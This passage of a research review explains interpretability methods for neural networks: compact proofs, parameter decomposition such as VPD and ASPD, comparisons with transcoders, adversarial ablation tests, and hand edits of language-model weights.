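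When Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further, they found that replacing the whole attention matrix with its strongest pattern caused only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when they simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper models. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

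The complaint that causal scrubbing is too strict applies even more to proofs, because a proof has to allow for the worst replacement, while causal scrubbing only averages over random ones. But errors that happen to cancel can't raise a proof's score, and neither can a lucky choice of test inputs.

Using their own account of the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on five items, in a third of the time it takes to check every input. The accuracy they could guarantee for the other networks was lower, either because the account describes those networks less well or because the proof was too crude. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the two earlier accounts any faster than by checking every input. That counts against those accounts, although Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs themselves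 and somebody else might find better ones.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations produced by any method, because such proofs favour explanations that are both accurate and simple. The examples so far are small. Besides the two tasks above, Wu and colleagues mention a proof that bounds the error of modular-addition networks without checking every pair of numbers. Gross and colleagues use transformers with no MLP layers or normalisation, and leave to future work whether the method can handle larger models that have both.

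## A language model broken down into pieces of its weights

Researchers can prove things about a tiny network's weights partly because they can work out by hand what each part does. A language model's weight matrices don't divide into obvious parts. One neuron or attention head may contribute to several unrelated computations, and one computation may be spread across several heads. Parameter decomposition looks for the parts automatically by splitting the weights into many pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the model needs only a few on any given input. Any combination of these pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of network.

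### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons and layers, but they form a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output on text that uses the fact, while removing those weights should make no difference on other text.

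The method looks for pieces that sum to the network's weights. The pieces should be as simple as possible, and each input should need only a few of them. Summing to the weights is a stricter requirement than matching the network's behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically. Braun and colleagues estimated each piece's importance from gradients, kept the pieces with the highest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each piece took up as much memory as the whole network.

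*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter, less compute-intensive version of parameter decomposition, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model. VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. For example, one piece might read the first of two inputs and write twice its value to the first output, while another reads the sum of both inputs and writes three times that to the second output. On the input (1, −1), the second piece reads 1 − 1 = 0, so removing it does not change the output. Any part of the matrix that these pieces don't cover goes into a leftover piece, which the method always treats as unimportant.

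A separate network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. The method tests these predictions by ablation, which means shrinking or removing pieces. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay intact, one with 0.3 may shrink to as little as 30 per cent of its strength, and one with 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the model's output changes little under these ablations, and it penalises every importance above zero. Some of the ablations are random. An adversarial optimiser chooses the others by searching for the most damaging ablation the predictions permit.

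The predicting network is a weak point. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model under study, and nobody has explained how it works. It also reads the whole text, including tokens after the one in question. Its size and this access could let it pick combinations of pieces that happen to give the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a near-perfect match would be trivial if training only ever removed all the unimportant pieces together.

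### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The paper illustrates the problem with a deliberately useless decomposition. For each training input, the decomposition has a piece that produces the model's output on that input when all the other pieces are removed. That piece counts as important only on that input. One last piece makes the total equal the model's weights and counts as unimportant on every input.

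A made-up model with two weights computes 2x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (2, 1). Its training data are the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2). Piece A is (3, 0), for the first input, and piece B is (4, 0), for the second. The last piece is what remains of the weights, (2, 1) − (7, 0) = (−5, 1).

| Pieces kept | Output on (1, 1), correct answer 3 | Output on (1, 2), correct answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the important piece | 3 | 4 |
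| A and B | 7 | 7 |
| The important piece and the last piece | −1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 4 |

The decomposition sums to the weights, uses one piece per input and gives the right answer when all the unimportant pieces are removed. But A and B wrongly suggest that the model ignores x₂, and they give no information about inputs outside the training data. The middle rows show the problem. If B were irrelevant to the first input, it should make no difference whether B is present.

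VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is missing or weakened. This also deals with components that cancel, like P and Q in the first section. If VPD treated both as unimportant, the adversary could remove one and keep the other, which would change the output, so both have to count as important.

The stricter rule should also let researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of pieces explains the first input and another set explains the second, a model containing both sets should work on both inputs. In the lookup table, combining A and B gives 7 each time. With a sound decomposition, researchers could start by explaining individual prompts, merge the explanations into an account of a task such as closing brackets, and eventually cover the whole model.

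Some evidence suggests that VPD avoids memorising inputs in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the available features, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones.

### Results on a model with 67 million parameters

The language model has four layers and was trained on a broad collection of text. VPD split 24 of the model's weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the point in the model's original training at which it had the same loss.

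| Pieces present | Loss | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces except the leftovers | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 per cent of its training, and the shortest description is missing most of what the model learned between then and its final loss of 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues note that few other methods report this measure. They found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10 per cent.

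The adversary did much more damage. The divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. If the original model gave a word a probability of 100 per cent, these figures would mean that the ablated model gave it 44 per cent, 2 per cent and practically zero. So some ways of ablating supposedly unimportant pieces destroy the model's output.

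It's unclear how bad this is, because it would be unreasonable to require complete robustness. Suppose 400 circuits that an input doesn't use each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some activation. Normally these contributions largely cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves about 200 × 0.01 = 2, which could change the output even though none of the circuits plays a meaningful role. The worst-case proofs in the previous section have the same difficulty with noise.

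Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same ablation for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune its choices to the noise in one of them. The test that gave 40.2 used this restriction, which makes noise alone a less likely explanation. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but suggest enough to cover the ablations researchers would realistically perform. They also don't know whether the current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations.

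### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less, under all three ways of counting them. But comparing losses favoured VPD, because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

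They then trained transcoders on the final output as well, and VPD lost its clear lead. The result now depended on what each replacement layer received as input. It could receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from the earlier replacements:

| Method | Increase in loss with original inputs | Increase in loss with inputs containing errors |
|---|---|---|
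| Per-layer transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs containing errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but did far worse under the other conditions. This suggests they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each MLP layer does. For someone interested in the mechanism, VPD's stability across conditions is stronger evidence for it than its original lead.

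VPD does less well on repeatability. Across training runs with different random seeds, the best-matching read and write directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.13. With their usual training, per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, no single piece is *the* mechanism for anything, much as with the rival circuits in GPT-2 small.

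VPD can also break down attention, a clear advantage over the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had shown it strongly. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and matches key pieces for "it" and "there". Explanations that treat each head as a unit would split up these computations.

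### Six pieces or 150

The choice of ablation also changes the explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways:

| | Search that removes all other pieces at once | Search with random and adversarial ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces found | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
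| Probability of "her" when an adversary ablates the others | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the six-piece explanation, four pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and the prediction fails when the adversary can choose which other pieces to leave in.

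Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce "her" but do not suppress pathways that promote other words. The intact model contains those pathways, so whatever suppresses them is part of how the model arrives at "her". The larger graph is also incomplete, since the adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. Nobody has worked out what most of the 150 pieces do.

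A second example compares the two kinds of test with the original model. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pieces that the second layer's attention uses to write its output at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. They also removed the same pieces from their graph for this prompt. With everything outside the graph left out, the probability stayed at about 1, which wrongly suggests that the pieces don't matter. With adversarial ablation of the pieces outside the graph, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

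Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large fraction of published circuits have this problem, because the searches that found them never used an adversary. The two examples don't show how large that fraction is, but they are consistent with Drori's results from pruning sparse models, where small circuits performed well even though their nodes behaved differently than in the full model.

The graphs give a first indication of how explanations might combine. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 pieces in the princess graph, at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not merge the two graphs and test the result.

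### Editing the weights by hand

A correct description of a piece should let us predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with the direction that promotes the letter "o". If the piece detects emoticons, the model should complete them as the surprised face ":o" and otherwise behave as before.

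The hand edit made "o" more likely where the researchers expected it to, but it also had side effects elsewhere, possibly because the edited layer feeds into another layer before the output. For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same change. With 10 training examples, this method caused less disturbance than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more in text generally. With 947 examples, it caused less disturbance in both. They call the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked.

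The edit mainly tests the explanation of what the piece reads. The experimenters discarded the piece's original write direction, so the result can't confirm what it used to write. But they derived the edit from their description of the piece, whereas ROME searches for a vector that produces the desired answer, so a wrong description would probably have made the edit fail.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran a stricter test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version of the method decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large piece. They applied it to a 12-layer model that completes the Python phrases "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the phrases. Removing the pieces specific to one phrase erased its completion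 and left predictions on other text almost unchanged.

They then chose two pairs of pieces and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, even where "np" or "pd" was the right continuation in an unrelated context. The swap tests both what the pieces read and what they write, and the pieces had never been trained to work after a swap. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the successes from many attempts. They note that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit, and that changing a model's knowledge of the world will probably be harder.

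*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a smaller hackathon project on the 67-million-parameter model, supports the same conclusion. It reports that fine-tuning worked better after the author restricted it to the one piece whose label mentioned only German. The author presents this as a sanity check, and the experiment is too informal to add much evidence.

### Tying pieces to activation features

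The weights can be divided in many ways, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow down the choice. Its method, ASPD, learns activation features and weight pieces together and pairs them one to one, so each piece is active only when its feature is. ASPD also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas VPD compares only the model's final output.

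Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and compared the results with VPD. In the first test, a language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In the second, they removed the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature, and measured how specifically this changed that feature, compared with removing random pieces:

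| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text identified, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd text identified, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Specificity relative to random pieces, ASPD | 3.1 times | 2.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Specificity relative to random pieces, VPD | 0.9 times | 0.5 times | 0.9 times |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, which is a serious reason to doubt that it scales. The comparison is limited, though, because VPD needs a lot of tuning, and Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed nearly the whole model together.

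More importantly, neither test measures whether the pieces are mechanistically faithful. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the weights and survive independent ablation, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD's pieces only have to reproduce a matrix's output when all the inactive pieces are removed, which is the test the lookup table passes. ASPD has far fewer pieces than training inputs, so it can't give each input its own piece, but its training does not rule out partial memorisation.

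Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of GPT-2 small's main weight matrices and found pieces that match the known roles of several heads in its circuit for naming the right person. In one S-inhibition head, removing a single pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. This supplies some of the weight-level evidence that they had left for later. The match with the known roles is inexact because one piece in an induction head tracks "a token after a name" rather than the more specific "a token after John". Cao and colleagues also knew which roles to look for, although they did not use those roles in training.

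### What the pieces leave unexplained

We can know which pieces a model uses without knowing what it computes with them. Like Anthropic, Bushnaq and colleagues summarise the connections between pieces in an attribution graph. Each edge is one number for one prompt, calculated by multiplying the source piece's activation and importance by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the target piece is to small changes in the source. That number does not show how the target would respond to a large change or to a different combination of inputs, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

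The numbers can also understate a piece's importance. Suppose a head gives one token 99.9 per cent of its attention because that token's score is far above the others. Lowering the score slightly barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing the piece that produces the score could redirect the head completely. To turn the graph into an algorithm, researchers would have to describe how the pieces interact at each neuron and attention head, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

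Even a perfect adversary would not solve the problem of redundant mechanisms. Suppose pieces A and B can each produce the right answer without the other. The predicting network can score A as important and B as unimportant. A then stays in place during every permitted ablation, so ablating B never changes the output, and the penalty on importance favours leaving B out. An explanation could omit the backup name movers in GPT-2 small in this way, since they matter mainly when the name movers are missing. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that decompositions may lose mechanisms like B, a concern they say is unresolved both for whole models and for chosen inputs. Someone who removed A to delete a behaviour might then find that B still produces it.
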